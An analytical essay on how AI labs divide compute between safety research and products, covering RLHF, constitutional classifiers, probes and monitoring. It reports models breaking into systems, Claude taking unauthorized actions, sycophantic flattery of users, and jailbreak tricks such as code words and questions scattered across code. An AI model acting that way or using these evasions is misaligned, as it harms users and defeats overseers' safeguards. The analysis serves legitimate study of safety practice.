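where p is the chance that the project works, V is its benefit if it does, T is the number of years before the benefit arrives, and d is the share of a benefit's value that survives each year of delay. The table scores three invented projects that need the same number of chips.

| Project | p | V | T | Score if d = 0.9 | Score if d = 0.5 |
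| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring tool for the next launch | 0.9 | 12 | 0.25 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| Fix for a model that cheats at coding | 0.7 | 15 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 7.4 |
| Way to supervise AI that outperforms its supervisors | 0.3 | 100 | 4 | 19.7 | 1.9 |

The long-term project scores almost twice as high as the others if d is 0.9, but about a fifth as high as the monitoring tool if d is 0.5. The two score the same when d is about 0.76, so the long-term project scores lower than the tool if leaders discount each year of delay by more than about a quarter.

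Labs don't publish how much they discount future benefits, and executives probably rely on judgment instead of a formula. But they are less patient because they budget by the quarter, often change jobs before a four-year project could finish, and worry that a rival will release a better model next month.

A lab may also count only the benefits it keeps for itself, even though a good way to supervise very capable AI would help its rivals and the public too. If the lab kept a fifth of the benefit, the long-term project would score 3.9 even with d at 0.9, lower than both of the other projects.

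### Intel's exit from memory chips

Robert Burgelman, a management professor at Stanford, used Intel to study how a company can make a major change before its leaders decide on it. Intel introduced DRAM memory chips in 1970 and did very well with them until Japanese firms began making better ones more cheaply. According to a Stanford GSB (1996) article on Burgelman's work with Andy Grove, then Intel's chief executive, many top managers still thought of Intel as a DRAM company when its share of the DRAM market had fallen to 2 or 3 percent.

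Intel's factories had limited capacity, and its managers allocated it according to the profit each product earned per wafer, the silicon disc that chips are cut from. As competition drove down DRAM profits, more and more wafers went to microprocessors under this rule. *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019) restates Burgelman's claim that mid-level managers had in effect taken Intel out of DRAMs in 1983 and 1984. Grove and Gordon Moore, who ran the company, endorsed the decision later.

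If a lab allocated chips by how much each use earned per chip-hour, it could gradually abandon a safety agenda without ever deciding to. Each quarter's allocation would look sensible on its own, and the lab's leaders could still sincerely call the agenda a priority.

Burgelman and Grove thought this kind of internal competition was healthy. They wanted companies to move resources toward thriving areas and make managers justify giving up immediate profits for strategic reasons. But they also thought top managers had to back some new initiatives before the market had tested them. A lab's long-term safety agenda needs that kind of backing, since the market may never test it.

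### Headquarters as a picker of winners

Burgelman's managers applied a rule, but in many companies headquarters chooses between projects directly. *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (Stein, 1997) models a company that can't raise enough money for all its projects. Headquarters controls all the projects, so it can move money from one to another, while a bank can only lend to a project or refuse. Stein called this "winner-picking." If headquarters picks well, the company becomes more valuable without raising more money.

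Frontier labs are in a similar position with chips. They often complain of being "compute constrained," meaning, according to a January article in Fortune (2026), that they lack the data center capacity for blue-sky research. By Stein's reasoning, a vice president who moves chips from a weak project to a strong one is doing the job properly.

The model also implies that headquarters may choose better when its projects are few and closely related. An executive who is too hopeful about language models will overrate all ten language-model projects but may still rank them correctly. When the executive compares a language-model project with one on the theory of AI oversight, the errors no longer cancel out, and the less familiar project is probably at a disadvantage.

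*Reallocation of Corporate Resources and Managerial Incentives in Internal Capital Markets* (Brusco and Panunzi, 2005), however, shows that winner-picking can do harm even when headquarters always picks the right project. Managers care about the funds they control, so they make less effort if they expect to lose them. Similarly, a safety lead who expects to lose chips at the next launch has little reason to prepare a two-year experiment. This is an economic argument for binding compute pledges, which would limit the lab's freedom to move chips but improve long-term planning.

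Scharfstein and Stein's *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* offers an explanation of why headquarters might fund the wrong projects. In its model, division managers lobby for resources, and weak divisions end up with too much. If lobbying matters this much inside labs, a safety team with a powerful sponsor could keep chips that its work doesn't justify, while a better team without a sponsor could get too few. Superalignment's loss of its sponsor, Ilya Sutskever, is as consistent with this account as with a simple preference for profitable work.

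### Where the comparison with safety research fails

Intel could measure how much money each wafer earned, but a safety experiment has no market price, so executives have to guess its value. They will probably assign the lowest value to the work that is hardest to explain. Intel's executives were slow to see how far its factories had fallen behind, but a collapse in chip prices in 1985 made the problem clear. A lab that underfunds research on deceptive models may get no such signal until it has a serious accident.

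If a lab drops a line of safety research, nobody else may be able to take it up, since some of the work requires access to the lab's own models and training runs. Rivals might do similar work, but they face the same commercial pressures. By contrast, when Intel stopped making memory chips, its customers could still buy good ones from Japanese firms.

Lécuyer thinks the usual accounts of Intel's recovery leave out its factories, which were the main source of its trouble. Moving capacity to microprocessors didn't fix them. Craig Barrett, the new head of manufacturing, fixed them by ordering a fundamental reform and adopting Japanese methods, and by the early 1990s Intel's plants matched those of its main Japanese competitors. A rule that compared products by profit per wafer could never have chosen this reform, because it helped every product. Such a rule couldn't choose alignment research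 that improves all of a lab's future models either. Barrett's reform was also a response to a crisis, since Intel seemed close to bankruptcy in 1985 and 1986.

### OpenAI's turn toward ChatGPT

The best-reported case of a lab moving resources from research to its main product began in late 2025. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times article reprinted in the Irish Times and based on interviews with ten current and former employees, says that OpenAI shifted resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. In December, Altman declared a "code red" to improve the chatbot after Google released a model that beat OpenAI's on independent benchmarks.

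Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that researchers who weren't working on language models were often refused, or got too little to test their ideas. One former senior employee described feeling like "a second-class citizen to the main bets."

Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account. He said long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment," with hundreds of projects that went beyond any single product. Both accounts could be accurate, because research on better language models can be long-term and foundational and still serve ChatGPT. Chen's statement therefore doesn't show how much was left for other work.

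The cuts did not single out safety. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E also felt neglected, although both were products, and OpenAI had shut Sora down by April 2026. A team's closeness to the flagship product seems to have mattered more than whether its work was commercial.

Andrea Vallone, who led model policy research at OpenAI, left for Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. A chatbot that discourages attachment may also hold its users' attention less well. Commercial pressure probably favors safety work that makes a product easier to sell, and gives much less support to safety work that might reduce its use, even when that work is closely tied to the product. Vallone didn't comment, so her reasons for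 leaving may have been different.

### The pressure of a stock market listing

OpenAI and Anthropic both prepared for stock market listings in 2026, and listed companies report results to investors every quarter. *OpenAI readies 'superapp' pivot ahead of planned IPO, FT reports* (Goria, 2026) described a product overhaul at OpenAI that June. The Financial Times, as covered by Engadget, reported that in August OpenAI described its changes to catastrophic-risk work as "streamlining" before the listing, after Altman had asked staff to cut back on side work. OpenAI denies disbanding the team concerned.

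Some critics saw the same priorities in OpenAI's legal documents. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) found that the company's tax filing for 2024 no longer said it would build AI that "safely benefits humanity." That year OpenAI had taken $6.6 billion from investors, which would have become debt unless the company restructured as a more conventional business. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, called the changes a sign that profit now ranked above safety. OpenAI said the words had changed "to serve the same goal," and it still refers to safety elsewhere. Mission statements don't determine how compute is allocated, so the change is weak evidence about budgets, but Ebrahim is right that it makes the boards harder to hold to account.

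Investors sometimes push for safety, because a scandal can cost them more than leaving out a feature. OpenAI shelved a planned erotic mode for ChatGPT after staff and investors raised concerns, according to a Financial Times report cited by Business Today (2026).

SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicted that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might decide that Anthropic was slow and too safe. It added that a high valuation could show that the market rewards caution. Anthropic has since gone public, and its founders can outvote other shareholders on most questions, which protects them from being replaced. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, so it doesn't need to please investors to pay next year's bills. A falling share price would still make it harder to raise money for chips and to keep staff who own shares.

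Anthropic's finances give a rough idea of how tempting it is to move chips from safety research to serving customers. Mowshowitz reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months, so second-quarter revenue was about $11.6 billion. Anthropic spent about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter. If a third of that went to serving customers, which is roughly the highest share consistent with its accounts, Anthropic earned almost $6 for each dollar of serving compute. The figure is closer to $3.50 if the 40 percent of revenue that comes through cloud companies was produced on those companies' own chips.

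At 4.4 percent of all compute, safety research would have used about $260 million of chips that quarter. Using those chips to serve customers could have brought in $0.9 billion to $1.5 billion, if there had been enough unmet demand. But capability research uses many times as many chips, so a lab could free up much more capacity there. Whether it would cut capability research first depends on how much it values having a better model next year.

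Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow its development alone. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants any other slowdown measures to apply to the whole industry. A company might take that position because it fears losing customers to rivals, or because it thinks a slowdown by one lab would achieve little.

### Staff fears about unreleased models

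*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 24, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that internal tests had made the models look difficult or impossible to contain, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use or stop training new ones. Researchers with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Several employees thought the executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

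OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It gave the example of delaying the early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

The employees were predicting what executives would do, so their fear isn't evidence that the companies have already cut safety work to make money. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, expressed a similar concern when he resigned from Anthropic in September. He said both were more focused on beating each other and their foreign competitors than on safety (PBS, 2026).

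If the sources are right about the models, commercial priorities may soon favor safety research more than they used to. A company can't sell a model it can't release, so research on controlling the model helps it earn back the cost of training. This incentive weakens if the company can profit from the model internally, for example by using it to speed up research or by selling its discoveries. Mills writes that some people favor keeping the most capable systems inside the companies. This would avoid some of the dangers of release, but it would also let a lab earn money from a model before solving the problems that made it unsafe to release.

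### OpenAI's pause and its monitoring bill

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems during testing. The company's response is the strongest recent evidence that a lab will give up commercial progress for safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested smaller ones. It also stopped research jobs that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each job before letting it resume. OpenAI said that these measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research."

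OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Small classifiers now check a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If an alert suggests a critical security violation, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring covers training and tests in which a model at least as capable as one called Sol uses tools, and all tool use by the newer Astra.

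OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it covers. This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent that OpenAI promised in 2023. Constantin's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reports that the company won't pass the cost on to customers. OpenAI hasn't said how much of its compute it monitors. If it monitored a quarter, the overhead would equal 5 percent of all its compute, more than Anthropic's safety research appears to use.

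OpenAI has sometimes put safety ahead of revenue, using scarce chips, delaying models it wanted to sell and moving its safety and alignment jobs to the new secure systems before other work. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also described the company as shifting resources toward safety, although OpenAI hasn't published how much alignment research gained. It paused training again in September, after its agents behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

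The case is weaker evidence against the claim that labs favor safety work with quick returns. Another break-in could have driven away OpenAI's customers, brought new laws or disrupted its listing, so a company that cared only about profit might also have paused. OpenAI funded monitoring, containment and alignment training on current models, all of which reduce the chance of another accident soon. Fortune (2026) reported in August that work on its customer-facing products continued. A new budget for research that won't help with any model now in training would be better evidence of a change in priorities.

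Anthropic's response followed a similar pattern. Constantin reported in mid-August that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company disclosed its own pause two weeks later, with some of its riskier training exercises still on hold. Anthropic said the pauses gave it time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. Its earlier freeze on most new product features had a more direct commercial cost.

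### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Safety agendas can also lose resources for noncommercial reasons. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into recognizable features. In March 2025, the team announced in a progress update by Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues that it would give basic research on them a lower priority.

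The team had wanted to know whether the features were useful for a practical job, and chose the detection of harmful intent in users' prompts. It compared them with a much simpler tool called a linear probe, which computes

P(harmful) = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the list of numbers inside the model, w and b are weights learned from labeled examples, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The rival probe used the autoencoder's features in place of x and could draw on only a few of them. If the features captured the real concept of harmful intent, this probe should have coped better with kinds of prompts that were missing from its training examples.

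The simple probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. A probe that used about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training autoencoders specially on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The researchers still found autoencoders helpful for spotting problems in datasets, but they no longer expected them to transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

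The team moved on to other interpretability research. Its decision looks scientific, but the method was tested on a practical task, detecting harmful prompts, which is useful to a company that sells a chatbot. Researchers who cared only about understanding models might have chosen a different test and been more patient with the method.

### Telling a commercial cut from a scientific one

Published results are a good sign that a lab cut a project for scientific rather than commercial reasons, especially if the researchers who did the work wrote them. Suppose labs publish negative results after half of their scientific cuts and 5 percent of their commercial ones. Finding such a paper would multiply the odds that a cut was scientific by ten. Finding none would only roughly halve those odds, since many failed projects never produce a paper. The lack of a paper is therefore weaker evidence of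 a commercial motive than a paper is of a scientific one.

Where the people and chips went, and what else lost resources at the same time, can also help show whether a project was cut for scientific or commercial reasons. DeepMind's researchers dropped one method and stayed in the same field. At OpenAI, employees described cuts to many unrelated projects within a few months, as the company concentrated on one product. Unrelated methods rarely fail scientifically at the same time, which suggests that the OpenAI cuts were commercial.

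It is harder to tell whether commercial priorities led to Jerry Tworek's departure from OpenAI in January 2026. Tworek, a vice president of research, wanted to work on models that keep learning from new data without forgetting what they already know. People close to him told the Financial Times that leadership rejected his requests for more chips and staff, which led to a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. People familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with the scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model design was more promising. Pachocki may have been right, but ChatGPT also used that design, so a commercial preference for it would have led to the same refusal.

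One way to judge such cases is to ask whether the lab would have continued the work if chips had been free. DeepMind's team would probably still have moved on, because its simple probes were cheaper and better. Tworek might well have had a chance to try his idea. The answer is least clear for researchers who received too few chips to test their ideas, because their projects could end for lack of results without the lab ever learning whether the ideas were good.

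## When an alignment method becomes part of the product

Some safety projects end because they succeed and the lab builds the method into its products. The people who train and run the models then take over the method from the researchers who developed it. This transfer, or absorption, brings the method far more money and data than a research team could get, but it also changes who decides whether the method is working.

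### Human feedback, from Atari to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning needs a reward. Video games supply one in the form of a score, but nobody has a formula for a well-cleaned table. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked whether people could teach a system a goal they could recognize but not specify.

The six researchers, three from OpenAI and three from DeepMind, showed contractors pairs of clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. Each clip lasted a second or two, and the contractor picked the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the choices. It gave each clip a score, and it put the chance that a person would prefer clip 1 to clip 2 at

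P = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. A clip that scores one point higher should win about 73 percent of the time. The robot or game player then practiced to raise its predicted score while contractors compared new clips.

On tasks that had a real score, success meant doing nearly as well as a system that could see the score. Most tasks took between 15 minutes and five hours of a contractor's time. The simulated robot also learned a backflip, which has no score, from about an hour of feedback. The labs published the method but did not get a product from it.

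The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, then left for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, according to Filan (2021). OpenAI's alignment researchers, under Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike, applied RLHF to GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) named the result InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

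About 40 contractors supplied the feedback. They wrote answers to some 13,000 prompts for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked the model's own answers to another 33,000. OpenAI used the rankings to train the reward model, then trained GPT-3 on 31,000 prompts to produce answers that the reward model scored higher. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models, so customers were now helping to define what the models were trained to do.

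The main measure of success was which answers the contractors preferred. They chose the full-size InstructGPT over GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, and they preferred even a version with less than 1 percent as many parameters as GPT-3. The practice stage took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, against 3,640 to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training a larger model. They also warned that labs might not adopt an alignment technique with a high "alignment tax," meaning one that made the model worse at other things. An alignment team was already arguing partly in commercial terms, though the paper was still very open about the method's limits. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time, and InstructGPT usually obeyed harmful instructions. The work also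 didn't address problems that would arise only with AI more capable than people.

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, used much the same method for conversation. People dispute how much credit or blame RLHF deserves for its success. One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano's defense of his early work, guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capability as $10 billion of extra investment, mostly because of RLHF. Another comment credits ChatGPT to John Schulman's team, which would probably have done this or something equally good anyway.

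By 2025 OpenAI was combining many reward signals to train ChatGPT. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update that April led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

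The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing it. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Lowe, who had left OpenAI by then, calling any use of thumbs-up data risky. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had pointed out a similar conflict between a customer that wants people to spend as long as possible on its platform and the people themselves.

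### Training on written principles

RLHF can take tens of thousands of human judgments, too many for anyone to read and work out what they teach. The judgments can also teach the wrong behavior, as when Anthropic's contractors rewarded evasive answers to harmful questions and its assistant learned to be evasive. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model could learn to be harmless from about ten written principles instead of human judgments about harm.

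In the first stage of training, researchers gave a model harmful requests, such as one for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi. The model answered, criticized its answer according to a principle drawn at random, and rewrote it, often several times. The researchers then trained the model on the final versions. In the second stage, the model wrote two answers to each request, and an AI judge chose the one that better fit a principle. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, as in RLHF, though people still supplied the judgments about helpfulness.

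Contractors then compared the models' answers and were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless ones. Models trained this way were less harmful than equally helpful RLHF models. The method also let Anthropic change a model's behavior without collecting new judgments about harm. All the listed authors worked at Anthropic, including its chief executive, and they published prompts and principles with the paper. They admitted that their choice of principles was ad hoc and that more automation could obscure how decisions were made.

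OpenAI's version, from 2024, is deliberative alignment. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as teaching a model to consult written policies in its private reasoning before it decides whether to help. Models trained this way refuse fewer harmless requests and are better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. OpenAI's paper has 15 authors, including Johannes Heidecke, Saachi Jain and Mia Glaese, who have all held senior posts in the company's safety organization, so people in charge of safety there have also worked on a method for current products.

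Outside researchers are still looking for the method's limits. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes some of the unsafe behavior of models trained with it to the base model, the model before safety training.

Anthropic now publishes a much broader constitution for Claude. Its safety roadmap set a goal of checking training data and Claude's behavior against this document. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company retired the goal on October 19. Adherence to the constitution is now a core metric in the automated assessment of each new model, and Anthropic has kept the public version up to date. But it no longer routinely checks a sample of its training data, because the check found nothing that other reviews had missed.

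Dropping a check that finds nothing is a sensible way to save effort, but a clean result from this one is only weak evidence that the data is fine. The check was meant to catch flagrant conflicts with the constitution that Claude itself could detect, and if Claude misunderstands a principle, it may miss the same mistake in the data.

### Filters on live traffic

A trained model can still be tricked, so labs also run separate filters on its inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first version, which was trained on artificial examples based on written rules about permitted and prohibited content. The filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. Running the model with them took 23.7 percent more compute than running it alone, and the share of conversations refused rose by 0.38 percentage points. The paper described both increases as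 limited and the system as practical.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported that those costs had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Attackers had also found ways around it. Some scattered a harmful question across a computer program and had the model reassemble it. Others got the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical ingredients, so that its answer looked harmless on its own.

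Anthropic's researchers responded with a classifier that reads each answer together with the question, which took 50 percent more compute to run. To reduce this, they had a smaller classifier, which uses a third of the compute, read everything and pass on only the suspicious tenth. Together the two use about 43 percent of the compute needed to run the large one on all traffic (1/3 + 1/10). Finally, they added a linear probe, which needs almost no extra compute because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says the probes build on the company's interpretability research.

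The table shows what each change achieved. The cost figures in the middle two rows are estimates based on ratios from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Design | Extra compute | Serious flaws attackers found | Flaws per 100,000 attack queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 24% | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads both together | about 36% | 2 | 0.9 |
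| Small classifier first, large one if suspicious | about 7% | 5 | 0.9 |
| Probe first, probe and large classifier if suspicious | about 1% | 1 | 0.5 |

The savings are much clearer than the gains in safety. If the fourth design were no safer than the third, attackers would still have found at most one flaw in it about half the time. Experts working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, for the third design, but nobody has reported one for the fourth. The fourth design refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests during a month of live traffic.

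Anthropic spent at most about $2 billion on compute for customers in the second quarter of 2026. Running the first classifier design on all of that traffic would have cost roughly $450 million more than running the last. That is more than the roughly $260 million of chips that safety research seems to have used in the quarter, so a lab has a financial reason to pay for research on cheaper classifiers.

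Google DeepMind researchers had found that simple probes spot harmful prompts better than sparse autoencoders do, and the company also uses probes in Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests probes on requests for help with hacking. The system it describes uses the probe's result when the probe's confidence is high and sends the other requests to a language model. It makes fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

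Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. One common design averages the scores of all the tokens in a prompt, so 20 harmful tokens in a document of 20,000 get a thousandth of the weight. The team did better with designs that use the highest-scoring tokens, or the highest-scoring short passage. The team also reported that the new probes did little to stop attackers who adapt to them.

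Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe the latest method in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. After each answer, Anthropic's system prompts Claude to assess briefly whether the conversation involves a harmful request. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, Claude Fable 5 flags 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones.

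A 1 percent false-positive rate still creates a lot of work. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, 100,000 conversations would produce 78 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. The assessments therefore include a priority score for human reviewers.

### What a method gains in production

A lab has to keep funding a filter it needs in order to sell its model, whereas a safety research team has to argue for its chips every quarter. In the plan by Dean and Larsen, the example lab moves chips from capability research to other uses, and the share used for safeguard classifiers rises from 4 to 11 percent as the lab serves more customers.

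Production also brings data on a scale that no research team could afford. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's human feedback platforms generated around 133 million exchanges in eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

The best argument for absorbing an alignment method into a product may be that real use tests it in ways its inventors wouldn't think of. Ouyang and colleagues made this case in 2022, describing alignment research as historically rather abstract and saying that work on models with real customers showed what was effective. Since June 2026, Claude's self-assessments have uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. OpenAI's own tests also failed to show its sycophancy problem, which became obvious within days of release.

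If product teams will develop something like RLHF anyway because their products need it, safety researchers may be able to leave it to them and work on the problems it doesn't solve. This only helps if the lab still employs people to work on those problems.

### What may get lost

Labs tend to judge a method's success differently once customers depend on it. The 2017 researchers asked whether a system had learned what people wanted, and by 2025 OpenAI was giving weight to whether users clicked thumbs-up. Classifier researchers now report compute and wrongly refused requests alongside jailbreaks. These measures are reasonable, since customers would drop a filter that was slow and often wrong. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that false alarms were still a problem in 2026 and that Anthropic was working to reduce them. But a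 team can do very well on these targets without learning anything about models that deceive their developers.

A safety method can also gain commercial uses alongside its original one. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 cover hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. Blocking distillation may keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it also protects Anthropic from competitors. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic began a public beta of misuse detection as a product feature for business customers whose conversations it doesn't store.

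Questions that fall between research and production may be nobody's responsibility. When OpenAI released the sycophantic update, some of its researchers were already working on related issues, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work wasn't part of the release process. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, yet nobody had the job of testing for it before launch.

Safety staff can also overlook a system because it is routine. Anthropic built its human feedback platforms to make models safer. Yet its biological weapons classifiers were off on those platforms for those eleven months, until April 2026, and so was the logging that would have shown it. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse when it went back over the transcripts, but its first risk report, in February, hadn't considered the platforms as a source of risk.

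Last, researchers may lose interest in a method's weaknesses once it works well enough to sell. Six years after the first RLHF paper, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) found in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that relatively little public work had systematically examined RLHF's flaws, although the method was already very popular. None of the paper's 32 authors listed a frontier lab as an employer. The labs may have studied the flaws privately, but then other researchers couldn't use the results.

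### Did exploration continue?

No lab has published the budgets needed to show that it did less open-ended research because an alignment method entered its products, so the evidence comes from individual cases.

OpenAI is a mixed case. About seven months after launching ChatGPT, it created the Superalignment team because RLHF wouldn't work on AI much smarter than its human judges. Leike, who had co-led the InstructGPT work, co-led the new team. So after RLHF became part of the product, OpenAI committed to more exploratory safety research, at least on paper. It then denied the team's requests for chips and closed the team, but competition for compute and the loss of the team's sponsor can explain that even if RLHF's role in the product had no effect.

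RLHF's commercial success may have convinced OpenAI's leaders that improving current models was the best way to do alignment research. Altman and Brockman answered Leike's resignation by stressing tight feedback loops and rigorous testing. The InstructGPT paper had defended work on current models in similar terms, calling an empirical feedback loop essential, though it conceded that this approach didn't deal with the problems of superhuman AI. If OpenAI's leaders did reason this way, that would be a real loss of exploration, but nobody has shown that they did.

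Anthropic has continued exploratory research alongside its product work. In 2026 it had AI agents work on how a weak model can supervise a strong one, and it trained a model on flawed exercises to study cheating. Leike, now at Anthropic, was also an author of the 2026 classifier paper, so product work hasn't kept researchers there away from longer-term questions. The safety reports for all its recent models include evidence from interpretability.

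Production work can also fund exploratory research. Anthropic wanted to test its biological weapons classifiers more thoroughly than its bug bounty did, so it built a system that searches for jailbreaks automatically. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human attack in 23 of 24 cases and tied it in the other. It did in a day or two what had taken people weeks or months.

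Anthropic also admits in the roadmap that it fell short of one of its goals, which favors the critics. It had planned to build deliberately misaligned models and check whether its assessments caught them, as a test of its case that its own models are aligned. It did some of this and published the findings, but "not as extensively as we had intended." It then retired the goal while it reconsiders which goals are most useful. Anthropic didn't say why it fell short, so product work may or may not have been the cause.

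Outside researchers are still studying the weaknesses of probes. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that a monitor can separate harmful cases from harmless ones almost perfectly in tests without recognizing the harmful content. It also cites a monitor that scored well in tests but made an agent less successful when the monitor was allowed to intervene. Kramár and colleagues also published the problems with their own probes. Research on probes has so far continued after their adoption in products, although they have been in production for much less time than RLHF.

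The general claim that exploration ends once a method is absorbed into a product therefore has weak support, and Anthropic is a counterexample. It is better supported that labs work hardest on the weaknesses that cost them money or that users notice. Anthropic cut the cost of its classifiers to about a twentieth within a year, and OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process only after a public failure. Labs face no comparable pressure to fix a weakness that doesn't yet lose them money or get noticed by users, such as a model's ability to hide its intentions from a monitor that relies on the model's self-assessment.

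## Safety frameworks and laws as guarantees of resources

Labs work hardest on the safety problems that cost them money, and a lab can deliberately make a problem expensive through its safety framework, its published policy on tests and safeguards. If a lab promises not to release a model until it has fixed a weakness, the weakness delays revenue, and executives have a reason to pay someone to fix it. OpenAI's Superalignment team never had this leverage, because none of the company's launches depended on the team's results.

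But a lab writes its own framework and can rewrite it. Governments have begun to turn parts of these policies into law, which is harder to change, though most of the new laws only require a lab to publish a framework and follow it.

### From a release condition to a budget

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) shows how a release condition can require a lab to fund safety work. Anthropic had to test its most capable models for a few dangerous abilities, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. If it could not show that a model was well below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it and apply stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). If those protections weren't ready and no temporary measure was adequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model. It would also pause training any model at least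 as capable until that model's security met the standard.

Each step requires staff. Researchers design the tests and run them on the lab's chips, engineers build filters, security staff protect the trained model from theft, and managers write reports for the chief executive. A vice president who cuts any of these people puts the launch at risk.

Anthropic's policy also required it to pay for safeguards when it was unsure how high the risk was. By early 2026, its models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, though the tests didn't show that the risk was high either.

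In a post about the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it developed its classifiers that block weapons requests to comply with ASL-3, which it activated in May 2025. The company might have built similar filters without the policy, since a chatbot that helped with a biological attack would also be a commercial disaster, but the policy gave the work a deadline.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, has two levels of danger. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI has to apply safeguards during development, so it can't avoid paying for them by keeping the model internal.

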